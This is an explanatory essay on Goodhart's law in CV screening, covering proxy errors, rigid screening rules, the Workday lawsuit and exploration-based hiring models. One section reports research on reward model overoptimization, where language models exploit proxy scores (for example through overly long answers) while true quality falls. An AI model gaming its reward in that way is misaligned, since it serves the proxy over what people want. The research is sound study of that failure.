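*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a pattern that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Suppose past applicants who mentioned the routing software twice were usually better than those who never mentioned it, so the filter adds points for each mention. A CV with forty mentions gets the top score, even though it probably belongs to someone who sells the software. An overly simple model can cause the same problem. If the filter fits a straight line to applicants with up to eight years' experience, it will still add points at thirty-five years, even if the benefit levels off at ten.

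*Causal* Goodhart happens only when the firm does more than select. Suppose planners with a certificate have done well, mostly because organised people both pass the exam and plan well. The firm now pays for all its agency staff to take the course before they apply for permanent posts. Nearly everyone then has the certificate but hardly anyone is more organised, so the certificate no longer helps the firm tell good planners from bad ones, even though nobody has become worse at the job.

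*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Suppose a recruitment agency earns a fee for each placement and has worked out which CVs the filter overrates. It sends those candidates to the haulage firm and saves its best planners for clients who read applications. Every CV is honest, but the agency has picked the pool to exploit the filter's errors. Manheim and Garrabrant use the name "cobra effect" for cases where the organisation's own incentive produces the behaviour, after a story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. If the haulage firm paid its drivers for every friend who got through the filter, it could expect them to coach their friends.

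### When extreme scores are mostly error

Whether harder selection eventually stops working depends heavily on how often the score is wildly wrong. For example, software might score ability perfectly for 199 of every 200 applicants, but add ten points to the remaining applicant's score after misreading a telephone number on their CV as years of experience.

If the firm keeps the top 10% of a large pool, misread CVs take up only a twentieth of the places, and the mean target value is 1.69. At the top 3%, the mean is 1.95, which is about its maximum. At the top 1%, half of the shortlisted CVs are misread and the mean drops to 1.45. At the top 0.5%, all of them are misread and the mean is zero, no better than choosing at random, even though the score is almost perfect by any ordinary test.

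A distribution has a *heavy tail* if values far from the average become rare only slowly. Suppose a score is the sum of a person's ability and an error with a heavy tail. If ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it exceeds 6 in about one person in a billion, while an error that exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x² exceeds 6 in one person in 36. Someone who scores far above 6 therefore almost certainly did so because of a large error.

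*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error distribution determines what happens under extreme selection. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The example of the misread telephone numbers resembles the weak form, because the firm ends up with average people.

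Selection on a proxy does worse than average only if the large errors fall on the worst candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, built such a case by dropping the earlier assumption that error is independent of the goal. In their example, the goal averages 1, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is small. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 when b = 3 and about 0.001 when b = 4, so here the lighter tail lowers the expected goal further. A hiring filter that rewards confident claims might have this problem if the least experienced people make the most confident ones.

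Majka and El-Mhamdi also cover the case where goal and error are both normal, as in the table. They call this case "benign" because the expected goal keeps rising even as the correlation among the selected falls towards zero. Their proof assumes that the error varies less than the goal. At a correlation of 0.4, the error varies slightly more than the goal, but the derivation above gives the same result without that assumption.

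In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) build on these results to make an argument about general-purpose AI. They model optimisation as keeping only the systems whose proxy scores are in the top fraction α, and examine what happens as α shrinks to zero. In their benign case, the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal first fades to zero (the weak case), then turns negative, and the expected value of the goal falls (the strong case). They acknowledge that their proofs cover only particular families of distributions. They argue that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal and the error can grow in any of the many ways the proxy doesn't constrain. They want a limit on how far developers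 optimise such systems, since nobody can find the breaking point in advance.

The mathematics doesn't establish that default. Being unable to measure a tail is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. A CV filter is also a much easier case than a general-purpose AI system. Its errors come from a fairly short list of inputs, and the firm can cap the credit each one earns, for example by ignoring experience beyond ten years or mentions of the software beyond three. A cap limits how far one misreading can lift a CV, but it won't help with a quality the score leaves out, such as Keane's convoy planning.

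### Rise and fall in reward models

The best-known measurements of a target rising and then falling come from language models. Developers often train these with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new answers. Its score is a proxy for what people want.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer could push such a score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored them with the gold model.

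One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. It works much like a firm that hires the top-scoring applicant out of n. They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the chosen answers' distribution had moved from the original one, a quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

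R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then ran the experiment up to 60,000 as a test, which it passed. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself instead of choosing among its answers, also produced a rise and a fall, with a slightly different formula. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores and less decline.

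They showed that normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data but stops being true when optimisation produces very long answers.

The gold labels in this experiment came from another model. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation, since the setup can't capture any gap between those labels and what people want. The curve shows what happens when one model is a proxy for another, and the gap between a hiring score and three years of good work could follow a different curve.

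Later work has mostly confirmed and refined the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the standard. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the formula.

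Growth of that kind is very slow. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, each answer's true quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain from M comparisons can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)), even if every comparison is relevant to the question being answered. The gain is therefore at most 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. They conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, because going further risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. They still use a model to judge true quality, and say that human preferences remain to be tested.

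*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, flawed objective tends towards disaster, but it also proves a theorem, Goldilocks' Law, that supports limited optimisation. The theorem's baseline is the best policy available to someone who knows nothing about the designer's wishes or the environment. However little information about those wishes an objective is allowed to carry, some objective within that allowance will beat the baseline if the system optimises it gently enough and stays close to the baseline. This requires that the policies tied for best without that knowledge differ in how well they would really turn out. The theorem shows only that a suitable objective and a suitable limit on optimisation exist, so it doesn't cover every flawed objective or give a way to find the limit. A firm would have to look for the limit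 by measuring the target as well as the proxy while it tightens the cut-off.

### Does a finite pool keep the pressure mild?

A hiring screen can choose only among applicants, so results about extreme optimisation may seem barely relevant to recruitment.

A firm selecting from a fixed pool of honest CVs loses plenty of good people, but it doesn't do worse by being strict. Suppose the correlation between proxy and target is 0.4 and the errors are normal. Keeping 50 of the 400 CVs gives a mean target value of 0.66, and the top scorer's expected value is about 1.2.

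However, a finite pool doesn't guarantee mild pressure. By the best-of-n formula, taking only the top scorer out of 400 gives a KL divergence of about 5, close to the top of the range that Gao and colleagues used to fit their curve, while keeping 50 gives about 2. We can't tell from these figures where a CV filter would peak, since that depends on the filter's errors, but hiring straight from the top of the list selects hard on the score. The pressure can also rise without anyone intending it. If 4,000 people apply next year and the manager still has one day for reading, the same 50 places go to the top 1.25%, and the shortfall grows from 0.99 to 1.55. CVs with misread telephone numbers would take about two of the 50 places this year, too few to matter much, but about twenty next year.

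### Applicants who write for the filter

The finite-pool argument also depends on the CVs staying the same whatever the filter selects for. Applicants can change their CVs to suit the filter, and a language model makes this easy.

Suppose an applicant asks a language model for twenty truthful versions of her CV, scores them with software similar to the employer's, and sends the one with the highest score. Her ability is the same in every version, so any increase in her score is error. The best of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If wording alone moves a CV's score by about a quarter of a standard deviation, picking the best version adds nearly half a standard deviation to her score. If all 400 applicants do this, the employer's filter chooses among 400 CVs already selected from 8,000.

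Many employers might use a language model to screen CVs too, and it could give higher scores to text like its own output. A firm can test its screener for this by having the model rewrite a few hundred old CVs without changing any facts, then comparing the scores of the two versions. Both versions describe the same person, so if the rewritten ones consistently score higher, the score is faulty.

The damage depends on who uses the tool. If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest model. Suppose instead that machine-written CVs raise the scores of half the applicants by half a standard deviation, and that these applicants are no more or less able than the rest.

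| Share kept | Mean target without the bonus | Mean target with it | Chance for a handwritten CV | Chance for a machine-written CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 5.8% | 14.2% |
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The firm would barely notice, because the people it selects are almost as good as before. The chance of getting through falls for applicants who write their own CVs, by more than 40% at the looser cut-off and about 60% at the stricter one. Someone like Keane, whose score was already too low, would have even less chance if she wrote her own. If weaker applicants used the tool more than strong ones, the large errors would start to occur in the scores of the worst candidates, and the mean target value could drop much further.

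Machine-written CVs could also make the score less informative about every applicant. A clumsy CV used to reveal something about the person who wrote it, and that information is lost when a model polishes every CV. If the correlation between score and target fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the top 10% would have a mean target value of 0.35 instead of 0.70. To get back to 0.70 by selecting harder on the same score, the firm would have to keep only about 6 applicants in 10,000.

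## Screening rules that reject atypical candidates

Before any software scores a CV, many employers apply fixed rules, such as "must hold a transport certificate", and reject any applicant who misses one, however strong the rest of her record. These rules need no training data, and anyone at the firm can read them, so an employer can't easily claim it didn't know what the screen was doing.

### How the software filters and ranks

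Employers usually handle applications with an *applicant tracking system*, a program that stores each application and follows it through recruitment. Many add a recruitment management system, which helps to advertise vacancies, score candidates and schedule interviews. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, describes how these systems narrow down applications. The recruiter enters requirements, such as a degree or a professional licence, and the software removes anyone who does not meet all of them. It then ranks the rest on preferences, such as years of experience or certain words in the CV, to select the people the recruiter will consider.

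Keyword matching can reject applicants who have the right experience but describe it in different words from the job description. At the haulage firm, a search for "route planning" would miss an army CV that lists "convoy movement orders".

Screening rules can reject an applicant for having something, such as a criminal conviction or a gap in employment, as well as for lacking something. A gap rule uses only the dates on the CV. If an applicant has been out of work for more than six months, the software rejects her and no recruiter sees the application, even if it meets every other requirement. The dates don't show why she stopped working. Fuller and colleagues mention difficult pregnancies, a relative's illness and a military spouse's new posting. The rule would treat Keane's eighteen months looking after her father the same as eighteen months of turning down work.

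A score at least lets strengths offset weaknesses. If it gave Keane points for her four years of convoy planning, those points could make up for the gap, whereas a gap rule would reject her regardless of her other qualifications.

### Eight reasonable requirements

Every requirement on a list can look harmless while the whole list rejects most of the people who could do the job. Suppose the haulage firm had used eight requirements instead of its learned score, and that 90% of capable applicants meet each one. If the requirements are independent, so that meeting one says nothing about meeting another, the share of capable applicants who meet all eight is

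0.9⁸ = 0.43

or 17 of the 40. That is the same number as the firm's learned score let through. Of the 23 capable people the list rejects, about 15 miss only one requirement.

The list is still somewhat useful. If 74% of the other 360 applicants meet each requirement, about 32 meet all eight, and the manager again gets a shortlist of about 50 people, a third of them capable. Together, the eight weak tests make a fairly strong one, but each extra test also removes more capable people.

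Real requirements are seldom independent. Suppose 40 capable applicants face eight requirements, and each requirement rejects four of them. If the same four missed all eight, the other 36 would get through. If nobody missed more than one, only 8 would get through. A 90% pass rate on each requirement can therefore mean an overall pass rate anywhere from 20% to 90%. Most lists probably let through more capable applicants than they would if the requirements were independent, because one unusual career tends to cause several misses. A former soldier may lack the civilian job title, the named software and the certificate, all for the same reason.

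With this kind of correlation, more of the capable people pass, but the rejections are concentrated among atypical candidates. Suppose 32 of the 40 have conventional careers and a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, while the other 8 have atypical careers and a 70% chance, so that the average is still 90%.

| Number of requirements | Capable people who pass if all 40 have the same chance | Conventional candidates who pass, of 32 | Atypical candidates who pass, of 8 |
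|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | 26 | 2 |
| 8 | 17 | 21 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 11 | 17 | 0.1 |

With eight requirements, about 22 capable people pass instead of 17, so the firm is better off. But a conventional candidate has a 66% chance of passing, while an atypical one has a 6% chance.

### What employers reported in 2020

Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020. A few months later they surveyed 8,720 people who were or had been "hidden workers", their term for people who want work, or more work, but whom employers' hiring practices overlook. The group includes carers, veterans and people without the usual qualifications.

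Among employers with a recruitment management system, 88% thought their hiring process rejected high-skills candidates who could do the job but didn't match the exact criteria. For middle-skills jobs, which typically need some training but not a four-year degree, the figure was 94%. Both figures combine the answers "sometimes", "often" and "always". Employers reported how often this happened, not how many candidates it affected, so a firm that rejected one capable applicant per vacancy and one that rejected 23 of 40 could both have answered "always".

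In the survey, 48% of employers whose software ranked or filtered candidates also used it to filter out middle-skills candidates with employment gaps of more than six months. Fuller and colleagues describe this as almost half the companies surveyed, but they asked only employers with such software. About 63% of all the employers surveyed had a recruitment management system, and 94% of those apparently used it to screen for middle-skills jobs, so a little under 30% of all the firms used the gap rule.

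Lists of requirements also tend to grow. For middle-skills jobs, 72% of employers reused an old posting or changed it slightly, and only 8% wrote a new one. Fuller and colleagues describe new requirements forming around the old ones like tree rings. In the example above, if the list grows from eight requirements to twelve, only 11 capable people pass instead of 17, even if nobody at the firm meant to be stricter.

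Fuller and colleagues blame the rejections on what employers wanted from the software. In the early 2010s an average job posting drew about 120 applicants. By the end of the decade a corporate posting drew about 250, of whom a company typically interviewed four to six. Employers bought systems to minimise the time and money recruiters spent choosing whom to interview, and the systems did that. Most of the business leaders interviewed for the study estimated that filtering removed at least half of the candidates. Employers also judge recruiters on how cheaply and quickly they fill posts, so recruiters have little reason to find out what an unfamiliar job, such as convoy planner, involves.

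Many firms hired people who didn't meet every requirement they had listed. Asked about the previous three years, 47% of business leaders said that half or fewer of their middle-skills hires had met every requirement in the posting. Only 21% said that all their high-skills hires had. Perhaps the software enforced only some of the requirements, or people got in by other routes, such as a referral. The calculation with eight requirements applies only to firms that enforce the whole list, and many evidently don't. Their managers were also willing to hire people who didn't match the list, which suggests that some of the requirements weren't necessary.

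The survey is good evidence of what executives believed, but it can't show how many capable people the filters rejected, because nobody measured how the rejected applicants would have performed. The closest evidence is that, among companies that had hired more than 40 hidden workers in the past year, about 60% said these workers did better than their usual hires on measures such as productivity and attendance. But those companies had chosen the workers they rated, and companies with bad experiences may have stopped hiring from the same groups. About a third of the companies that had hired no hidden workers gave the same favourable answer.

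Accenture's role in the study is another reason for some caution. It supplied staff and expertise for free, two of the four named authors run parts of its talent business, and the first author, Harvard professor Joseph Fuller, was a paid member of one of its programmes. A consultancy that advises on hiring has an interest in finding that companies hire badly. The study's estimate of 27 million hidden workers in the United States is also not a count of people rejected by software, and 63% of those workers already had part-time jobs.

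Newer figures are weaker evidence. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a report by MyPerfectResume, a CV-writing service, that found 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools automatically rejected "up to 50%" of applications before anyone read them, which could mean as few as 1%. Neither figure shows how many rejected applicants were capable.

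### Have employers already accepted the losses?

The survey can also support the opposite conclusion, that these filters don't diverge from what employers want. Employers set the filters, and around nine in ten of those who use them know that the filters reject capable people but keep using them. They may have weighed that loss and accepted it.

For a firm like the haulage company, that could be a sensible decision. It needs one planner, and 17 capable people on the shortlist is plenty. If it accepted anyone who met at least seven of the eight requirements, about 33 of the 40 capable applicants would get through, but so would about 123 of the others, and the manager would have to read for more than 15 hours instead of 5. If ability among the capable applicants follows a bell curve and the manager can always spot the best person, the best of 33 is on average only about 0.3 standard deviations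 better than the best of 17. Many managers would reasonably prefer to save the ten hours, and most of the harm from the strict list falls on the people it rejects.

The trade-off is much worse when capable applicants are scarce. If only two people in the pool can do the job, the strict list rejects both of them about a third of the time. In the survey, 69% of executives said they had fewer candidates than they needed, and 67% thought the candidates weren't good enough. If a firm can't fill its posts and knows that its filter rejects people who could fill them, the filter probably isn't doing what the firm wants.

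As with the learned filter, a manager can approve of a gap rule and still regret losing Keane, but his approval is a considered judgement only if he knows roughly how many capable applicants the rule rejects. The executives in the survey knew that there was a loss, but they described its size only as "sometimes" or "often". If the haulage manager saw that he could find 17 capable people in 5 hours of reading or 33 in more than 15, and chose the first option, he would have endorsed the strict list. He would need a sample of the rejected applications to get those figures.

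People within the same employer also have different aims. A recruiter who has to fill posts quickly and cheaply may be happy with a gap rule. The hiring manager has to work with whoever gets the job, and if the planner is poor, his lorries leave half empty. Only about a third of the companies surveyed involved hiring managers in writing or updating job descriptions. At the others, the recruiter may have approved a filter based on the description without the manager having considered it.

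The objection therefore holds for a firm that has plenty of capable applicants and a hiring manager who has seen the figures. The survey doesn't show that most employers are in that position.

### Searching for skills instead of gaps

Fuller and colleagues propose that employers search for the experience a job needs instead of excluding people for what they lack. In one of their examples, the employer looks for a total of five years' experience in technical sales and service, rather than requiring applicants to have held a similar job in recent months. The years count whenever they occurred, so the rule does not penalise a career break.

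The haulage firm could require a total of three years' experience planning vehicle movements, whether civilian or military. Keane has four, so she would pass if the software recognised the terms on her CV. Someone would therefore have to know that armies employ convoy planners and what the army calls that work.

Rewording negative rules as positive requirements doesn't help if the list stays the same length. If 90% of capable people pass each of eight rules, the list rejects as many of them whichever way the rules are worded. The firm can reject fewer by dropping requirements that have little to do with the job, or by letting applicants miss one. In the example with two groups, accepting anyone who meets at least seven of the eight raises an atypical candidate's chance of passing from 6% to 26%.

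Fuller and colleagues also suggest using AI to identify which features of current employees' backgrounds are associated with success, then searching for candidates who have them. But a sidebar in the same study warns against AI that uses past results to predict future success, because it can strengthen the barriers to new groups. The warning seems right, since current employees are the people the old filters let in. The study reports no trial of either kind of search, so the case for the proposal rests on reasoning alone.

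### *Mobley v. Workday*

People often leave work because they are ill, so a rule against gaps in employment may also raise questions under disability law. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in San Francisco, make that argument about Workday, one of the largest suppliers of recruitment software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He says employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Three other applicants have since joined him as named plaintiffs, and together they allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026), Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She has let the plaintiffs argue *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice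 disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

Jill Hughes, a plaintiff who has had asthma and cancer, alleges that hiring software can treat medical leave, employment gaps and similar patterns as signs of poor health, and screen people out because of them. On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed this claim to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that defends employers, explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026) that the decision was procedural. Lin had already allowed Hughes to amend her disability claim, and she ruled that the new allegations fell within that permission. In an episode of the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they add that Workday had challenged only whether Hughes was allowed to make the allegations, not whether they were sufficient.

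*Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Lin "largely upheld" the discrimination claims, which means that the plaintiffs may continue to argue them. Lin made no finding that Workday's software penalises gaps or discriminates against people who have been ill. The passages that Maatman and colleagues quote from the complaint describe what such tools "can" do, and the plaintiffs still have to prove what Workday's tools did.

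Workday denies the allegations. It says that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits such as race, age or disability, and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm they don't harm protected groups. Ignoring protected traits doesn't fully answer Hughes, because a gap in employment isn't one of them. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race but still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

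Workday's bias-testing data might give a better answer, but the plaintiffs can't see it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand it over. She held that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, 2026).

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone whom Workday's AI tools had screened, potentially millions of people. The plaintiffs argue that the tools rely on historical hiring data and apply the same screening logic across employers, according to a later episode of *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November. It also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the case to claim age discrimination. The hearing on the plaintiffs'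 request is scheduled for March, according to a Reuters report translated in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* (2026).

Workday's reply comes close to arguing that employers have endorsed their own filters. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer turns on and configures the features itself, and that most have never used the one that compares the skills on a CV with those in the job posting. If that is right, the court may have to look at each employer's settings separately. Sellers cites a figure from court filings of about 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's software, but this doesn't show how many of them a person had read.

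There have been few such cases so far. Experts cited by Boursorama think this may be because many applicants don't know that employers use AI to screen them. Keane received only a form email, so she couldn't tell whether she had been rejected because of a gap rule, a missing certificate or a tired manager.

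## Learned scores and candidates with few precedents

A firm that uses a learned score can reject Keane even if it has no rule against gaps or military careers. The score was learned from past applications, and hardly any of them came from people like her. Nobody at the firm chose to exclude convoy planners, so there is no explicit rule for its staff to find.

### Scoring someone with few precedents

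Logistic regression, a common type of scoring model, treats each CV as a list of traits, such as years of planning experience or whether the applicant holds a certificate. It multiplies each trait by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the applicant would get the label. Training finds the weights that best fit the past cases.

Rare traits make this unreliable. If the firm had seen two convoy planners and hired both, the best-fitting weight for convoy planning would be enormous. Developers therefore often penalise large weights, so that a trait counts for much only if enough cases support it. One such penalty, LASSO, sets the weight of a poorly supported trait to exactly zero, so the program scores an applicant who has the trait as if she didn't.

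A simpler calculation shows the effect. Suppose a large haulage company has interviewed 1,000 people and hired 100, an average of 10%. Four of those it interviewed were former convoy planners, and it hired two of them. Half is an impressive rate, but four people are very few. A standard way to allow for this is to add some imaginary applicants who do only as well as the average, say 20 of them, of whom the company would hire two:

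(2 + 2) / (4 + 20) = 17%

If the company had interviewed 40 convoy planners and hired 20, the same calculation would give 22/60, or 37%. With a cut-off at 25%, a new convoy planner would get an interview if the company had already interviewed 40, but not if it had interviewed only four, even though it hired half of them in both cases.

Pulling the estimate towards the average is sensible, since two successes in four could easily be luck. Over many small groups, estimates adjusted like this are usually more accurate than the raw rates. The harm comes from combining the adjusted estimates with a strict cut-off. A screen that keeps the top eighth of applicants rejects nearly everyone with an average score. The score alone doesn't distinguish applicants who have average scores because plenty of evidence shows they are average from those who have them because there is hardly any evidence about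 them.

Keane's experience may also be lost before the program calculates a score. If the software has no field for military planning, her record shows only that she has never held a planning post and has an eighteen-month gap. Both traits are common enough among past applicants that the program has learned firm weights for them.

### Why the outcomes don't correct the score

A company gets no results for the people it rejects, so a bad score may not improve as the company collects more results.

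Suppose the company also overrates former parcel-depot supervisors. It has hired 10 of the 20 it interviewed, but that was luck, and in the long run it would hire only 15% of those it interviews. It would hire 40% of convoy planners if it interviewed them.

| | Depot supervisors | Convoy planners |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed so far | 20 | 4 |
| Hired so far | 10 | 2 |
| Score, with 20 imaginary applicants added | 30% | 17% |
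| Interviewed next year | 60 | 0 |
| Hired next year | 9 | 0 |
| Score after next year | 21% | 17% |

The company interviews 60 supervisors, most of them do badly, and their score drops below the cut-off. The convoy planners' score stays where it was, because the company interviewed none of them. Interviews therefore tend to correct scores that are too high, but scores that are too low can last indefinitely. Testing the model on past cases held back from training won't reveal the problem if those cases also include only people the company interviewed.

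Some ways of filling in the missing outcomes make the problem worse. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes two common ones. A supplier can train the model to predict whether a recruiter chose to interview someone, or it can predict hiring and count everyone who got no interview as a failure. Both treat a recruiter's decision as if it were evidence about the applicant. If ten convoy planners apply next year, get no interview and are recorded as "not hired", the score for convoy planners falls from 17% to 12%. Another ten the year after would lower it to 9%. The haulage firm that rejected Keane has this problem because it marked every past applicant "hired" or "not hired".

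### Amazon's CV tool

A model can also treat a group badly even when trained on plenty of data. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report citing five people familiar with the project, Dastin (2018) described a system that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs.

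By 2015 Amazon had found that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming languages, and more to verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon removed the effect of the terms it had found, but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random.

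Dastin reports that the models in Amazon's hiring tool learned from CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men, but he doesn't say what label they predicted. People often cite the tool as one that copied past human choices, which is a reasonable interpretation but goes beyond what he reports. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argues that a system looking for CVs like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

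If the tool did learn from past choices, more data of the same kind would only have made it better at copying them. But in Keane's case, a few dozen interviews with convoy planners could correct the score if the interviewers judged the planners fairly, though the company needs a reason to hold those interviews.

### A bonus for uncertainty

A gambler with several slot machines faces a similar choice. Playing the machine that has paid best so far earns the most if its record is a reliable guide, but trying the others might reveal a better one. Researchers call these *bandit problems*, after an old name for slot machines. In hiring, a standard model always picks the applicants with the highest estimates, while an exploring model sometimes picks an applicant partly because her result would be informative.

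Li and colleagues used a method called the *upper confidence bound*, which adds a bonus to each estimate:

score = estimated chance of being hired + α × B

B measures how unusual the applicant's traits are compared with the training data, and α sets how much that counts. For a single trait x with an average of x̄,

B = |x − x̄| / √Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where the sum runs over everyone in the training data. Suppose the data covers 400 people whose experience averages 5 years, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The sum is 2,500 and its square root is 50. An applicant with 6.5 years' experience has a B of 1.5/50, or 0.03, and one with 10 years has a B of 5/50, or 0.10. The full formula does the same for many traits at once and takes account of how they vary together.

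Suppose the model gives the typical applicant a 0.30 chance of being hired and the atypical one 0.25. A standard model would select the typical applicant for an interview. With α = 1, the scores become 0.33 and 0.35, so the atypical applicant gets the interview. Any α above about 0.71 reverses the order. Li and colleagues used 1.96, which gives 0.36 and 0.45.

The bonus shrinks as the data grows. With 1,600 people in the training data and the same spread of experience, the two values of B would halve. If the estimates hadn't changed, the scores at α = 1 would be about 0.32 and 0.30, and the typical applicant would be ahead again. Atypical applicants therefore get a temporary advantage, and the system continues to select them only if enough of them succeed.

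### The test at a Fortune 500 firm

Li and colleagues tested both approaches on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs. The researchers trained a standard model, using LASSO, on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They ran it on applications from January 2018 to April 2019, alongside an exploring model that started with the same estimates. Each model selected as many people as the recruiters had, and was retrained on its results after every 100 applicants.

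| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hiring yield | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |
| Interviews needed for 100 hires | 1,000 | about 310 | about 370 |

*Hiring yield* is the share of interviewed applicants who receive an offer and accept it. Both models had far higher yields than the recruiters, but the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected. These applicants made up about 13% of the pool. The exploring model more than doubled their share but produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. By the end of the period, the two models' estimated yields were practically the same.

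The models' yields are estimates because nobody ran either model live. When a model selected someone the recruiters had rejected, Li and colleagues had no outcome to look up, so they used the results of similar applicants whom the firm had interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in ten people with a certain kind of record and the model would have selected all ten, the one known result counts ten times. This fails if that person was better than the other nine in some way the data doesn't show.

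That assumption is reasonable here, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standardised information in the data. Two other checks also supported the models. The first compared interviewed applicants, whose outcomes are known, on whom the standard model and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed. The firm had hired 17% to 20% of those the standard model rated higher, but only 5% to 8% of those the recruiters' model rated higher. The second check used the random assignment of applications to strict and lenient recruiters. The case for the models is therefore fairly strong, but the exact yields are less certain, especially for unusual applicants whose estimates rest on a few interviews.

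The missing outcomes also limited what the models could learn. In an example from the study, a model might select 50 theatre graduates for interview when the firm had interviewed only five. The model could learn only from those five, so its estimates for theatre graduates would stay uncertain for longer than a live system's would.

To test how the models would handle a larger change, Li and colleagues ran simulations in which one group's chance of being hired rose until every member would have been hired. When the group was Black applicants, the exploring model soon began selecting them almost exclusively. The standard model detected the change much later because it selected so few of them. A standard model can still correct itself slowly, as long as it selects a few people from the group it underrates. Danielle Li remarks in Axios' *When robots are recruiters* that the standard approach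 "works if you think history is complete".

The exploring model can select a higher share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, even without data on race. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender, that share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated yield fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, because the model no longer had data on a trait that most applicants shared, and Asian applicants' less common education and work histories stood out more. The bonus thus rewards whatever is unusual in the recorded data. It would help Keane if the data included military planning, but not if the software had already discarded that information.

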